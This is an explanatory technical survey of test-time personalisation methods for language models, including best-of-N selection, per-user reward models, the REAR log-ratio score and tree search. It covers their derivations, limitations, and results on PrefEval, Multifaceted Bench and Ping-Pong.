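true win rate ≥ N/(N+1) − N·ε_pw

If the scorer gets 1% of pairs wrong, the guarantee is strongest at N = 9, where it is 81%. It falls to 78% at N = 16, and there is no guarantee at N = 100.

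The paper's main theorem compares best-of-N with every other way of selecting from samples. In the worst case, no method can guarantee a loss of win rate much below the smallest value, over all M, of

M · ε_pw + E_M

where E_M is the sum of max(0, π* − M·π_ref) over all answers. This is the part of the ideal policy that would require raising some answer's probability more than M-fold. If the ideal policy always returns the study group, which the model suggests 20% of the time, E_M is zero from M = 5 upwards and the expression comes to 5·ε_pw. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the optimum up to a logarithmic factor.

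This is consistent with the earlier result. The cases where best-of-N fails in Huang and colleagues' analysis involve rare answers whose true reward differs greatly from their score. Such answers can change the average reward a lot but hardly affect how often the chosen answer wins. Sriraman and Block also show that a low ε_pw does not guarantee a small loss of expected reward.

Best-of-N can still suffer from reward hacking when performance is measured by win rate. The paper's remedy is to draw N answers and return one at random from the top 1/M of them. In the quiz example, with M = 5 and a large N, the user gets the study group 95% of the time. The paper proves that the loss is then at most a constant times E_M + M·ε_pw + 1/N, so for a fixed M the guarantee keeps improving as N grows. It also proves that the pessimistic method can do arbitrarily worse on win rate. But M needs tuning too,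 because with M = 100 the user would get only the quiz.

The paper is purely theoretical, and its results are simplest when the opponent is the original model. To cover other opponents, such as a stronger model, Sriraman and Block assume that the opponent is at most L times as likely as the original model to give any particular answer. They call a similar assumption about the ideal policy unrealistic for long answers.

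The right measure depends on the preference. For someone who finds games tedious, the win rate seems reasonable. For someone with a nut allergy who asks for recipes, a model with a 95% win rate could still give a few dangerous answers. The expected reward would reflect those answers if the reward penalized them heavily enough.

### Adapting the caution to the prompt

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) return to expected reward and argue that the right amount of caution varies from prompt to prompt. They rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and assume that the share of answers within u of the top score is u^(1/κ). Under this assumption, only one answer in 100,000 scores above 0.9 when κ = 0.2, compared with 63% when κ = 5. They call the tail heavy when κ is large, meaning that many answers score close to the maximum.

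Upper bounds on the lost reward exist for two ways of weighting answers: the exponential weights of the RLHF optimum and the linear weights of the pessimistic method. When top scores are rare, scorer errors add about the same amount to both bounds, and exponential weights gain more because they pick out the few high-scoring answers. When top scores are common, picking out those answers gains less. The error term for exponential weights then grows without limit as selection becomes more aggressive, while the term for linear weights stays bounded. Because these results compare upper bounds, they suggest but don't prove which method should do better on a given prompt.

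Best-of-Tails estimates κ for each prompt from the highest √N scores, using a standard statistical formula, the Hill estimator. It then sets

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

weight = (1 + (α − 1)·score/λ)^(1/(α−1))

and draws one of the N answers with probability proportional to its weight. Here λ controls how aggressive the selection is, and the researchers set κ₀ to the median κ across prompts. As α approaches 1 the weights become exponential, and at α = 2 they form a straight line. With λ = 0.1, an answer that scores 1 gets 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 under exponential weights, 2.9 times at α = 1.5 and 1.8 times at α = 2.

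Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with up to 1,024 samples. Best-of-N typically improved and then declined, while the pessimistic method levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the pessimistic method and avoided the decline. Hsu and colleagues found the same pattern on general chat prompts, though there they used another reward model as a proxy for the true preference.

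The method may be less suited to personal use. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate of κ is noisy below about 50 samples, and with 16 samples it would rest on only four scores. The bounds also take the scorer's average error as given, and for an individual user that error may be the main problem.

### How correlation limits the gain

In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) measured scorer errors for individual users. They used five writing tasks from the LaMP and LongLaMP benchmarks: news headlines, titles of scholarly papers, abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. For each task, they chose the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories. They gave a 4-billion-parameter model a few of each user's earlier texts, and it generated up to 30 candidates in the same style.

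The researchers had no stated preferences from these users, so they used ROUGE as a stand-in for the true reward. ROUGE measures how many words a candidate shares with what the user wrote, and how long the shared sequences are. The study therefore concerns a writing style that the system must infer, which may be harder to score than a stated preference.

Zhang and He derive a simple law for the gain from selection. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores and the true rewards, and let σ̂ and σ be their standard deviations. If the true reward rises on average in a straight line with the score, then

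expected true reward = average reward + ρ · (σ/σ̂) · (score − average score)

The best of N scores lies about c·σ̂·√ln N above the average, by the expected-maximum calculation, where c is a constant. Substituting this for the last bracket cancels σ̂:

gain = ρ · σ · c · √ln N

The gain is proportional to correlation times spread times √ln N. With normally distributed scores, a perfect scorer gains 1.77 standard deviations at N = 16. A scorer with a correlation of 0.5 gains 0.88, less than a perfect scorer gains with four samples.

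Under the same assumptions, an accuracy in the P-GenRM tests corresponds to a correlation of ρ = sin(π·(accuracy − ½)). This gives about 0.20 for the judge, which was 56.4% accurate, and about 0.65 for P-GenRM, which was 72.7% accurate. These correlations are probably too high for best-of-N, because the test pairs often came from different models and so differed more than two samples from one model would.

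According to this law, the gain keeps growing with N whenever the correlation is positive. The law therefore can't produce the rise and fall in the quiz example, where the scorer is reliable on most answers but wrong about the highest-scoring ones. Zhang and He acknowledge that correlation tends to be lower among high-scoring answers, and that selection depends mostly on those answers.

### Reversed questions and constant scores

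An average correlation can hide two kinds of failure. For some questions the correlation is negative, so the scorer systematically prefers the worse candidates. Zhang and He call this reward hacking, although here selection does harm from the second sample onwards. For some users the scorer gives every candidate nearly the same score, which they call collapse and define as a correlation below 0.1. Their law for a whole population replaces ρ with

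(1 − α) · [(1 − β)·ρ₊ − β·|ρ₋|]

where α is now the share of collapsed users, β is the share of reversed questions among the other users, and ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the average correlations on normal and reversed questions.

The paper's figures for scholarly titles show how much this matters. A single reward model trained on all users had a correlation of 0.300 on normal questions and −0.261 on reversed ones, and 46% of questions were reversed:

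0.54 × 0.300 − 0.46 × 0.261 = 0.162 − 0.120 = 0.042

Another 17% of users had collapsed, which reduces the result to 0.83 × 0.042 ≈ 0.035. At N = 16, the expected gain is 1.77 × 0.035, or 0.06 standard deviations, and 1,000 samples would raise it to only 0.11. In the experiment, this reward model did no better than picking a candidate at random.

On product reviews, training a separate reward model for each user gave a slightly higher average correlation than the pooled model, 0.43 against 0.40, but the models for 25% of users collapsed and selection worked less well overall. Collapse was most common among users whose candidates all had similar ROUGE scores. A model trained to minimise squared error can achieve a low error on such a user by always predicting the average.

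Prompted judges did no better. A 4-billion-parameter model with a description of the user compared headlines in pairs and agreed with ROUGE 49.9% of the time. A larger GPT model's scores had a correlation of 0.10 with ROUGE. ROUGE is a crude standard, but the GPT model also failed a test that doesn't depend on it. When it scored the user's real headline among the candidates, the headline ranked 12.7th out of 30 on average, compared with 15.5th by chance.

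### A scorer that learns its own uncertainty

Zhang and He's remedy is a per-user reward model that predicts a mean μ and a variance s² for each candidate. If y is the candidate's ROUGE score, training minimises

½ · log s² + (y − μ)² / (2s²)

When the model can't predict y well, it can reduce the loss by raising s², which gives that example less influence on μ. The log term keeps the model from predicting high variance everywhere. A second training term trains the model to rank the best candidates correctly. The system selects candidates using only μ. The researchers also tried selection rules that used the variance, and none did better.

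Averaged over the five tasks, the share of collapsed users fell from 15% with ordinary per-user models to zero with the probabilistic model, and the share of reversed questions fell from 25% to 6%. The effective correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.61. Zhang and He report that by N = 30 the probabilistic model had closed between 51% and 84% of the gap between random and perfect selection. The itemised figures they give for that range come from two variants that add a written description of the user to the prompt. In the main setup, the figure for headlines was about 49%.

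The absolute gains were sometimes small. For abstracts in the weaker of the two variants, ROUGE rose from 0.243 to 0.261, and it is unclear whether the user would notice. The gain was larger for product reviews in the stronger variant, where ROUGE rose from 0.259 to 0.337, close to the 0.352 of perfect selection.

The study also compared selection with training the writing model for each user through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the rest fixed. Selection with the probabilistic scorer beat this baseline on three of the five tasks with only 5 to 10 candidates, but not on the other two. On headlines, selecting among the LoRA-trained model's candidates improved results further, but the gain was smaller, partly because the scorer had learned from a different model's candidates.

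Both methods require training for each user. Training the scorer took 19 milliseconds per example, compared with 59 for the writer, but selection uses more computation per request. Writing one headline took about 1.5 seconds of computation and scoring it took 2.3 milliseconds, so ten candidates need roughly ten times as much computation as one answer from the LoRA-trained model.

The scorer also needs a long history. For headlines, it was trained on up to 3,000 scored candidates per user. With all the data, selecting from 30 candidates raised ROUGE from about 0.128 to 0.179. With half the data, ROUGE reached 0.141. With a tenth, it reached only 0.130, slightly less than the 0.134 from selecting among five candidates, which may be a small case of reward hacking or noise. Zhang and He say their method can't handle new users. P-GenRM needs only about three past choices, but it relies on a scorer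 trained on many other people. Both systems have little information about a user who has typed only "I dislike games".

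## Splitting the reward into a question term and a preference term

REAR builds a scorer from a single sentence, such as "I dislike games", and the model's own probabilities. It measures how much the sentence changes the probability of an answer and gives that change more weight than the model does. Zhang and colleagues justify this by splitting the reward that the model appears to maximise into a question term, for answering the question, and a preference term, for satisfying the stated preference.

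### How a log-probability becomes a reward

The derivation treats an answer as a series of steps. Let s be the question plus the part of the answer written so far, a the next token, and s′ the text after adding a. The answer's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards.

In RLHF, the policy maximises its expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Zhang and colleagues move part of this penalty into the reward:

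r₀(s,a) = r_train(s,a) + β · log π_ref(a|s)

Here r_train is the reward used in training. The rest of the penalty becomes a bonus of β times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible tokens. So r₀ rewards text that was likely under the reference model, as well as what people preferred.

The best policy for r₀ plus the entropy bonus satisfies

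β · log π(a|s) = r₀(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the total of rewards and bonuses that this policy can expect from s onwards. A token is likely if it earns a high reward itself or leads to text from which high rewards follow. Solving for the reward gives

r₀(s,a) = β · log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

When we add this up over a finished answer y to a question x, every value in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The value after the last token is zero, so only the starting value remains:

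total r₀ = β · log π(y|x) + V(x)

V(x) is the same for every answer to x, so if the model is optimal for r₀, ranking answers by r₀ gives the same order as ranking them by log-probability.

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derived the same formula for any model trained to predict the next token, with or without RLHF, and concluded that every such model already contains a reward model. Its first author, Yi-Chen Li, also worked on REAR, and the REAR conference slides by Zhang and colleagues start from the same idea, that "the base model is already an implicit reward model."

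### From two rewards to one score

The rest of the derivation compares the model with and without the preference p in its prompt:

1. Assume that without p, the model maximises r₀.
2. Assume that with p, it maximises r₁ = r₀ + α·r_p. Here r_p is the reward for satisfying the preference, and α is the weight that the model happens to give it.
3. Replace α with a chosen weight α̂, which gives the new reward r₀ + α̂·r_p.
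4. Let λ = α̂/α. Since α·r_p is r₁ − r₀, the new reward equals r₀ + λ·(r₁ − r₀), or (1−λ)·r₀ + λ·r₁.
5. Write r₀ and r₁ as log-probabilities and add them up over the answer. The values in the middle cancel as before, leaving only starting values that depend on the prompt.
6. Drop the starting values, which are the same for every answer, and β, which only rescales the result.

This leaves the REAR score:

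S = Σ [ (1−λ) · log π(token | question) + λ · log π(token | question, preference) ]

Each probability also depends on the earlier tokens of the answer. Rearranging the score separates the two terms:

S = log π(y|x) + λ · [ log π(y|x,p) − log π(y|x) ]

The question term is the answer's log-probability without the preference in the prompt. The preference term is the log-ratio in brackets, which is positive if the preference makes the answer more likely. With λ = 0 the preference has no effect on the ranking, and with λ = 1 the score is the log-probability under the preference prompt. Values of λ above 1 give the preference more weight than it has in that log-probability.

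Suppose one sampled answer suggests a game and another suggests a study group. The game answer has a log-probability of −40 without the preference and −46 with it. The study-group answer has a log-probability of −48 without the preference and −47 with it. These values are for exact wordings, so the corresponding probabilities are far smaller than the 0.8 and 0.2 used earlier for the two kinds of answer.

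| λ | Game | Study group | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −40 | −48 | Game |
| 1 | −46 | −47 | Game |
| 8/7 | −46.9 | −46.9 | Tie |
| 3 | −58 | −45 | Study group |
| 20 | −160 | −28 | Study group |

Without the preference, the game answer is e⁸, or about 3,000, times as likely as the study-group answer. Adding the preference cuts this ratio to e¹, or about 2.7. The preference has a strong effect, but not enough to make the study-group answer more likely. Each unit of λ narrows the initial 8-point gap by 7 points, so the study-group answer scores higher once λ exceeds 8/7.

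The score takes little compute. Generating the answer already produces its log-probabilities with the preference in the prompt. Running the finished answer through the model once more, with the preference removed from the prompt, gives the log-probabilities without it.

### What the derivation assumes

Zhang and colleagues prove that a preference term exists by defining r_p as (r₁ − r₀)/α. Any two rewards have a difference, so the same proof would give a "preference term" even for text that states no preference. The proof therefore doesn't establish that r_p measures how satisfied the user would be. In one of the paper's tests, an irrelevant preference text brought no benefit on mathematics problems.

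Assuming that both policies are optimal also establishes little on its own, because any policy that gives every token some probability is optimal for at least one reward, β·log π(a|s). With that reward, every V(s) is zero and the formula above holds automatically. The assumption matters only if the reward also reflects something people want. Zhang and colleagues infer that it does from the model's training on massive datasets, which makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove it.

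*Generalist Reward Models* goes further. Li and colleagues note that many different rewards lead to the same policy, so nobody could recover the true reward even from perfect knowledge of how experts write. They therefore ask only whether the model's reward predicts the right choice between two answers. Suppose that expert writing is optimal for the true reward, and that the model's log-probability for every token is within ε of the experts'. Then the predicted chance that people prefer one answer to another is off by at most

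β · H · ε / 2

where H is the number of tokens. For a 300-token answer with β = 1, this is 15 percentage points if ε is 0.001. If ε is 0.01, the bound exceeds 100 points and guarantees nothing.

REAR can magnify such errors. At λ = 20, it multiplies the two log-probabilities by −19 and 20, so in the worst case the error in the score is 39 times the error in a single log-probability. The actual error is probably much smaller, since both log-probabilities come from the same model and shared errors largely cancel.

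The derivation also uses the same β with and without the preference, and a large λ makes this assumption surprisingly important. If β were 10% larger without the preference, the correct score at λ = 20 would be

20 · log-ratio − 0.9 · log π(y|x)

and the question term would count against an answer instead of for it. Zhang and colleagues don't consider this case. Nothing guarantees that a model has the same β for both prompts.

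Finally, nobody can measure α, because the probabilities determine only the product α·r_p. Doubling r_p while halving α would leave them unchanged. Zhang and colleagues interpret λ as the ratio of the preference's weight at test time to its weight in training, but this doesn't help anyone choose λ, because the weight in training is unknown. Setting λ = 20 multiplies whatever weight the model gives the preference on that question by twenty, which could be too much for one model and too little for another. The researchers chose λ by experiment.

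### Does the log-ratio track satisfaction?

Bayes' rule gives another way to read the preference term. If all the probabilities came from one consistent distribution, then

log π(y|x,p) − log π(y|x) = log P(p|x,y) − log P(p|x)

The right-hand side is how much the answer raises the probability that the user stated this preference. In the example, seeing the study-group answer makes "I dislike games" 2.7 times as likely, and seeing the game answer makes it about 1/400 as likely. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) interprets a closely related method this way. Under this interpretation, a large λ counts the same evidence many times. The equation is only approximate for a real model, because real models aren't trained to give consistent probabilities for a prompt and an answer in either order.

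The formula also suggests a way for the score to go wrong that Zhang and colleagues don't discuss. An answer can reveal the user's preference most easily by repeating it. Suppose the words "Since you dislike games" have a log-probability of −25 without the preference and −3 with it. If we put them in front of the game answer and leave its other probabilities unchanged, the totals become −65 and −49. At λ = 20 the score is then 255, far above the −28 for the study group answer.

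A model that has just written those words will seldom then suggest a game, so this exact choice would rarely arise in best-of-N sampling. A more likely problem is that an answer that restates the preference scores higher than an equally suitable one that simply follows it. Some users may like the acknowledgement, but it also counts in the answer's favour with PrefEval's judge.

The log-ratio also includes every other effect of the preference text. If "I dislike games" also makes the model's answers more solemn, a large λ will favour solemn answers, although the user never asked for them. *Generalist Reward Models* includes a similar warning that training a model on its own reward could amplify the model's existing biases.

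Some direct evidence suggests that log-probabilities reflect stated preferences. Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a prompt describing what the user wanted and had it choose between two answers by their log-probabilities. On Multifaceted-Bench, which contains a wide range of user-specific preferences, it chose correctly 59% of the time on average, compared with 57% when it judged the pairs in words and 50% expected from guessing.

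In another test, the researchers used prompts for four fields, including academia and entertainment, from the paper that introduced the test data. With each prompt, the model was most accurate on comparisons from the matching field. On academic comparisons, accuracy was 77% with the academic prompt and 30%, well below chance, with the entertainment prompt, so the prompt clearly changed which answers scored well. Both tests correspond to λ = 1, so they don't show whether exaggerating the prompt's effect improves the choice.

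### Large weights, long answers and unfinished answers

At λ = 20, the score is almost a pure log-ratio. A one-point lead in the preference term outweighs a deficit of up to 20 points in the question term, so an answer could score higher than another even if it were nearly 500 million times less likely as a reply to the question alone. The question term can still matter when answers differ in length, because their log-probabilities can easily differ by a hundred points or more.

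Best-of-N sampling limits the damage because REAR draws its candidates from the model with the preference in the prompt, so it chooses only among answers the model was reasonably likely to give. A system that searched for the highest-scoring text of any kind would lack this protection.

The score also depends on length, because it adds up tokens without dividing by their number. When the model writes with the preference in its prompt, each token changes the score on average by

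(λ − 1) · KL − entropy

where KL is the divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the preference. At λ = 1 the first part vanishes, and longer answers tend to score lower. At λ = 20 the direction can reverse. If the entropy is 0.5 nats per token, longer answers tend to score higher once KL exceeds about 0.026 nats. With KL at 0.05, each extra hundred tokens would add about 45 points.

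This calculation follows from the score's definition, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how REAR affects the length of the chosen answers. Any effect on length would matter for their evaluation because LLM judges also tend to favour longer answers. Dividing by length would be an obvious remedy, and *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* does average its token rewards. But the derivation gives a sum, and replacing it with an average can change the ranking.

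Unfinished answers raise a different difficulty. The values in the middle cancel only once the answer is complete. If a partial answer has reached state s, its exact reward so far is

β · S + Z(x) − Z(s)

where Z(s) = (1−λ)·V(s) + λ·V(s,p), and V(s,p) is the value with the preference in the prompt. Z(x) is the same for all partial answers to the question, but Z(s) is not. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the simple log-ratio form holds only for whole answers. They nevertheless use S to choose between partial answers in a tree search.

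The partial score measures only the text written so far, not where it is heading. Suppose two study plans have the same score after three paragraphs, but one has just introduced "a fun challenge to finish". That plan's next paragraph will probably contain a game, but its score doesn't reflect this.

*Generalist Reward Models* estimates the missing values, V(s), from the model's logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into token probabilities. But adding the same constant to all the logits at one step changes V(s) without changing any probability. Next-token training therefore doesn't determine V(s), and a value computed this way depends partly on an arbitrary constant.

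### Earlier uses of the log-ratio

Researchers had subtracted one log-probability from another long before REAR, usually to choose the next token.

| Method | Raises the score | Lowers the score | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | Likely under a model trained on wanted text | Likely under a model trained on unwanted text | Choosing tokens |
| Contrastive decoding | Likely under a large model | Likely under a small model | Choosing tokens |
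| Classifier-free guidance | Likely with the prompt | Likely without the prompt | Choosing tokens |
| REAR | Likely with the preference | Likely without the preference | Ranking answers |

*DExperts* (2021) adds the difference between two trained models' predictions to those of a third model, for example to avoid toxic text. This takes two to three times as long as using the third model alone, and a new preference would require new training. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) removes the need for this training by subtracting a small model's predictions from those of a large model in the same family. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more often, so the subtraction penalises those faults.

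*Contrastive Decoding* also shows that a pure log-ratio can favor nonsense. In one example, the sensible next token, "1961", had a probability of 0.1 under the large model. The nonsense token "NetMessage" had a probability of three in a billion, but its probability under the small model was even lower, so it had the highest log-ratio. The ratio also undervalues obvious choices. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability close to 1, so its log-ratio is close to zero even though it is correct.

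Li and colleagues remedy this with a plausibility rule, comparing log-ratios only among tokens that are at least a tenth as likely as the large model's top choice. REAR has no such rule, but drawing candidates from the model has a similar effect, since a token with a probability of three in a billion will almost never appear. The ratio is also unstable when its denominator is tiny, so *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* adds a small constant to both probabilities.

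Classifier-free guidance is REAR's closest relative. It came from image generation, and Sanchez and colleagues adapted it to text. For each token they use

log π(token | no prompt) + γ · [ log π(token | prompt) − log π(token | no prompt) ]

With γ in place of λ, this formula is the REAR score for one token, except that it leaves out the whole prompt rather than only the preference. Sanchez and colleagues also describe a version that contrasts the prompt with any other text, which includes REAR's case. Zhang and colleagues compare REAR with DExperts, contrastive decoding and Drift, but not with classifier-free guidance. The new parts of REAR are therefore its derivation from rewards and its use of the formula to rank whole or partial answers.

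The results for guidance support a moderate weight. With γ = 1.5, LLaMA-7B's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage rose from 73.6% to 81.3%. On arithmetic problems, low values of γ improved accuracy but high values reduced it, though the answers still had the right format. REAR can probably use a weight as high as 20 because it only picks among answers the model has already written. Guidance changes every token, so its effects build up over an answer.

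*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) applies guidance to system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and adds a plausibility rule that excludes tokens that are improbable under the normal prompt. The paper concedes that this abandons the probabilistic interpretation, but reports that it works well in practice. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that guidance is still not widely used for language models at test time, and uses the same contrast in post-training instead.

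REAR's way of adding a term to an unknown reward comes from the control of robots and vehicles. Li, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Residual Q-Learning*, start with a policy that imitates human behaviour, such as driving. They want to add a requirement without losing the human style, so the new reward is

ω · r + r_R

where r is the unknown reward behind the human behaviour and r_R is the added one. As in REAR, the policy's log-probabilities stand in for r. The method then learns, or estimates by search, how much each action contributes to the new total.

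Li and colleagues also face a constant they can't measure. Their formulas contain ω multiplied by the original policy's temperature, which plays the role of β and is unknown, so they treat the product as a single number and tune it. *Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) continued this line of work, and five of its six authors also worked on REAR.

In residual Q-learning, an engineer writes r_R explicitly, for example as a penalty for leaving a lane. REAR has no such formula for "dislikes games", so it infers the added reward from how the model responds to the sentence. If the model misinterprets the sentence, residual Q-learning doesn't show how to correct the error.

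### Splitting preference into many dimensions

A reward can also be split without a stated preference. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, look for the main ways in which people's choices differ, and then find the mix that suits each user. They call the result Decomposed Reward Models. The method works as follows:

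1. Take about 550,000 pairs of answers in which a person or an AI model chose the better one.
2. Run each answer through a language model or reward model, and record its embedding, a list of a few thousand numbers that represents the text.
3. For each pair, subtract the rejected answer's embedding from the chosen one's.
4. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which these differences vary most, each at right angles to the others.
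5. Use the top 100 directions as separate scorers. Each gives an answer a score according to how far its embedding lies in that direction.
6. For a new user, test every scorer on a few of the user's own comparisons. Give more weight to those that predict them well, and add up the weighted scores.

Luo and colleagues argue mathematically that preference learning leads to the same directions as PCA, though they describe the connection as approximate. The argument seems to contain a sign error. They replace 1 − σ(x), where σ is the Bradley–Terry formula, with ½ + cx and leave c unspecified, but c is −¼. With a negative c, the only solution to their final equation is a direction of length zero. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments.

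In the experiments, individual directions matched recognisable qualities. With a small reward model, Gemma-2B-RM, one direction picked the more humorous answer 96% of the time, compared with 69% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. The researchers reported the best of 100 directions, which favours the method, but the best of 100 random guessers would be expected to reach only about 64% on a little over 80 comparisons.

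They then tested the weighted mixture using five qualities, including humour and scientific rigour, in place of users, with five comparisons for each quality.

| Scorer | Gemma-2B-RM | Llama3-8B-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| 100 random directions, best variant | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| 100 PCA directions | 90.0% | 93.1% |

With the smaller model, random directions accounted for more than two thirds of the improvement, so much of the benefit came from having many scorers and reweighting them. PCA added a smaller but clear gain.

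REAR needs only a preference stated in words, while Decomposed Reward Models need a user's past choices and have no direct way to use a stated preference. The five comparisons they use are far fewer than the thousands of scored examples behind Zhang and He's per-user models, but results were unstable with only three. The directions in Decomposed Reward Models are also fixed in advance, so a dislike of games may not match any of them. Luo and colleagues did not inspect each direction by hand to find out what it represents.

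## Selecting and searching with the split reward: the REAR experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the REAR score both for choosing among finished answers and for deciding, during generation, which partial answers to continue.

### Ranking finished answers

For best-of-16, the system draws 16 answers at temperature 1 with the preference in the prompt and returns the one with the highest REAR score. The score requires one extra pass over each finished answer, without the preference in the prompt. This pass takes little time because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once, but generates new text one token at a time. The procedure needs no second model, but it does need the log-probabilities of a given text, which many commercial services don't offer.

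### Searching line by line

Like speculative rejection, a tree search drops weak answers before they are finished. It then uses the saved computation to generate new continuations of the better ones.

Zhang and colleagues use diverse verifier tree search (DVTS), which comes from Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models*, a study of mathematics problems. The researchers there began with beam search, which keeps the best partial solutions from a common pool and generates several continuations of each. A trained reward model estimated how likely each step was to lead to the right answer. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, beam search with a budget of 4 was as accurate as best-of-16. But on easier problems with large budgets, it did worse than best-of-N, because all the partial solutions it kept could come from a single high-scoring step.

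DVTS avoids this by dividing the budget among separate trees, which compete only at the end. With REAR as the scorer, four trees and four continuations per tree, it works like this:

1. Start four partial answers to the same prompt.
2. Write four possible next lines for each one, stopping at the line break.
3. Score the partial answers, and keep the best one in each tree.
4. Repeat until the answers are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

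This is the Hugging Face design. The REAR paper's pseudocode selects a diverse set from all the continuations but doesn't define diversity.

Choosing at every line selects much more strongly than choosing once among complete answers. Suppose an answer has ten lines whose scores are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread. The best of four candidates for a line scores on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so ten choices add 10.3 line-level standard deviations. The standard deviation of a whole answer's score is only √10 ≈ 3.16 times that of a line, so one tree ends up about 3.3 standard deviations above the average answer. Best-of-N would need about 1,000 complete answers to match that. Real lines depend on one another, so the true advantage is probably smaller. Stronger selection also exploits any errors in the scorer more.

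### Why partial answers are hard to score

An ordinary reward model learns from finished answers, and its scores for unfinished ones can be close to chance. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *From Outcomes to Processes*, using dialogues with two answers, one marked as better. Reward models scored the opening of the better answer higher in 57% of pairs when both answers were cut after 5 tokens, and in 60% when they were cut after 50, compared with 50% for guessing.

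Some of this is unavoidable, since a good answer and a bad one may begin the same way. Xie and colleagues also used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 in place of human judges of the openings, and at 50 tokens these models, too, matched the full-answer preference less than 65% of the time. Retraining reward models on shortened answers raised the largest model's agreement at 50 tokens to 64.7%.

Search can still help when the reward model scores partial answers poorly. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a search that used an ordinary reward model to choose between chunks of text produced answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the model's usual ones 66% of the time. The figure was 67% for best-of-16 and 70% for the search with the retrained reward model.

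REAR can score a partial answer without any such training, which Zhang and colleagues present as an advantage over general reward models. But the partial score doesn't account for how the answer will continue, and they don't report how often it agrees with the final ranking. They also didn't run the tree search with an ordinary reward model, so their experiments don't show whether REAR judges partial answers better than one.

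### The three benchmarks

PrefEval contains 1,000 preferences, each paired with a question, on 20 everyday topics such as travel and shopping. Each preference comes in one explicit and two implicit forms, and the REAR experiments use all three. The model writes an answer when the user has stated the preference ("explicit preference" in the tables below) or mentioned it in passing ("implicit preference"). When the user has only accepted or rejected earlier suggestions ("implicit choice"), the model must pick the one option out of four that fits the preference. Software can check this choice without an LLM judge.

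GPT-4.1 graded the written answers. Zhao and colleagues found the 5% error rate for a different judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, and Zhang and colleagues don't report a similar check of GPT-4.1.

Multifaceted Bench gives the model a detailed description of what the user wants, and the judge grades each answer from 1 to 5 against criteria written for that case.

Ping-Pong tests role-playing, which Zhang and colleagues treat as following a preference for a certain character. In *PingPong*, Gusev (2024) had one language model play the character, another play the user, and several others judge the conversation for consistency, entertainment and fluency. Each tested model took part in 64 conversations, and the automatic grades correlated strongly with human ones. The REAR experiments instead used GPT-4.1 as the judge and had the small model under test also play the user. These conditions were the same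 for all methods, but Gusev's comparison with human grades doesn't directly cover them.

### Results with a small model

Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion parameters. The baseline is the preference prompt with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token. In self-judged best-of-16, the model grades its own answers. Amulet and Linear Alignment change the probability of each token as the model writes.

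| | Preference prompt | Self-judged best-of-16 | Amulet | Linear Alignment | REAR best-of-16 | REAR tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit preference | 67.0 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 64.2 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
| Implicit choice | 71.5 | 74.7 | 70.4 | 78.0 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| Implicit preference | 12.0 | 12.9 | 13.1 | 12.8 | 16.2 | 19.1 |
| Multifaceted Bench | 75.3 | 76.1 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
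| Ping-Pong | 2.97 | 3.01 | 2.87 | 3.01 | 3.07 | 3.03 |

The clearest gain is on explicit preferences. If the researchers used all 1,000 pairs, a score near 70 has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a gain of 7 or 11 points is unlikely to be due to chance. On implicit choices, Linear Alignment did about as well as REAR. The tree search raised the implicit-preference score by more than half, but the model still failed on about four questions in five.

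The gains on the other two benchmarks are small. On Multifaceted Bench, the gain is 1.5 points out of 100, which is less than a tenth of a point on the judge's five-point scale. On Ping-Pong, REAR gained at most 0.1, and the paper gives no margin of error. The paper reports that the tree search scored 11.6% higher overall than the preference prompt. That figure averages all five rows of the table, so Ping-Pong, with scores near 3, hardly affects it.

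The comparison with self-judging best isolates the effect of the scorer, because both methods choose among 16 answers from the same model. REAR leads by 5 points on explicit preferences. However, although the self-judging prompt included the preference, the model was asked only whether an answer was "helpful, harmless, and accurately follows instructions". Asking directly whether the answer satisfied the preference might have worked better.

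### When the preference is far back in the conversation

Zhang and colleagues also inserted unrelated conversation between the preference and the question. These are the scores for explicit preferences:

| Inserted turns | Preference prompt | Self-judged best-of-16 | REAR best-of-16 | REAR tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 16.0 | 29.9 | 33.4 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 18.3 | 20.7 |
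| 20 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 14.8 | 16.6 |
| 50 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 7.2 |

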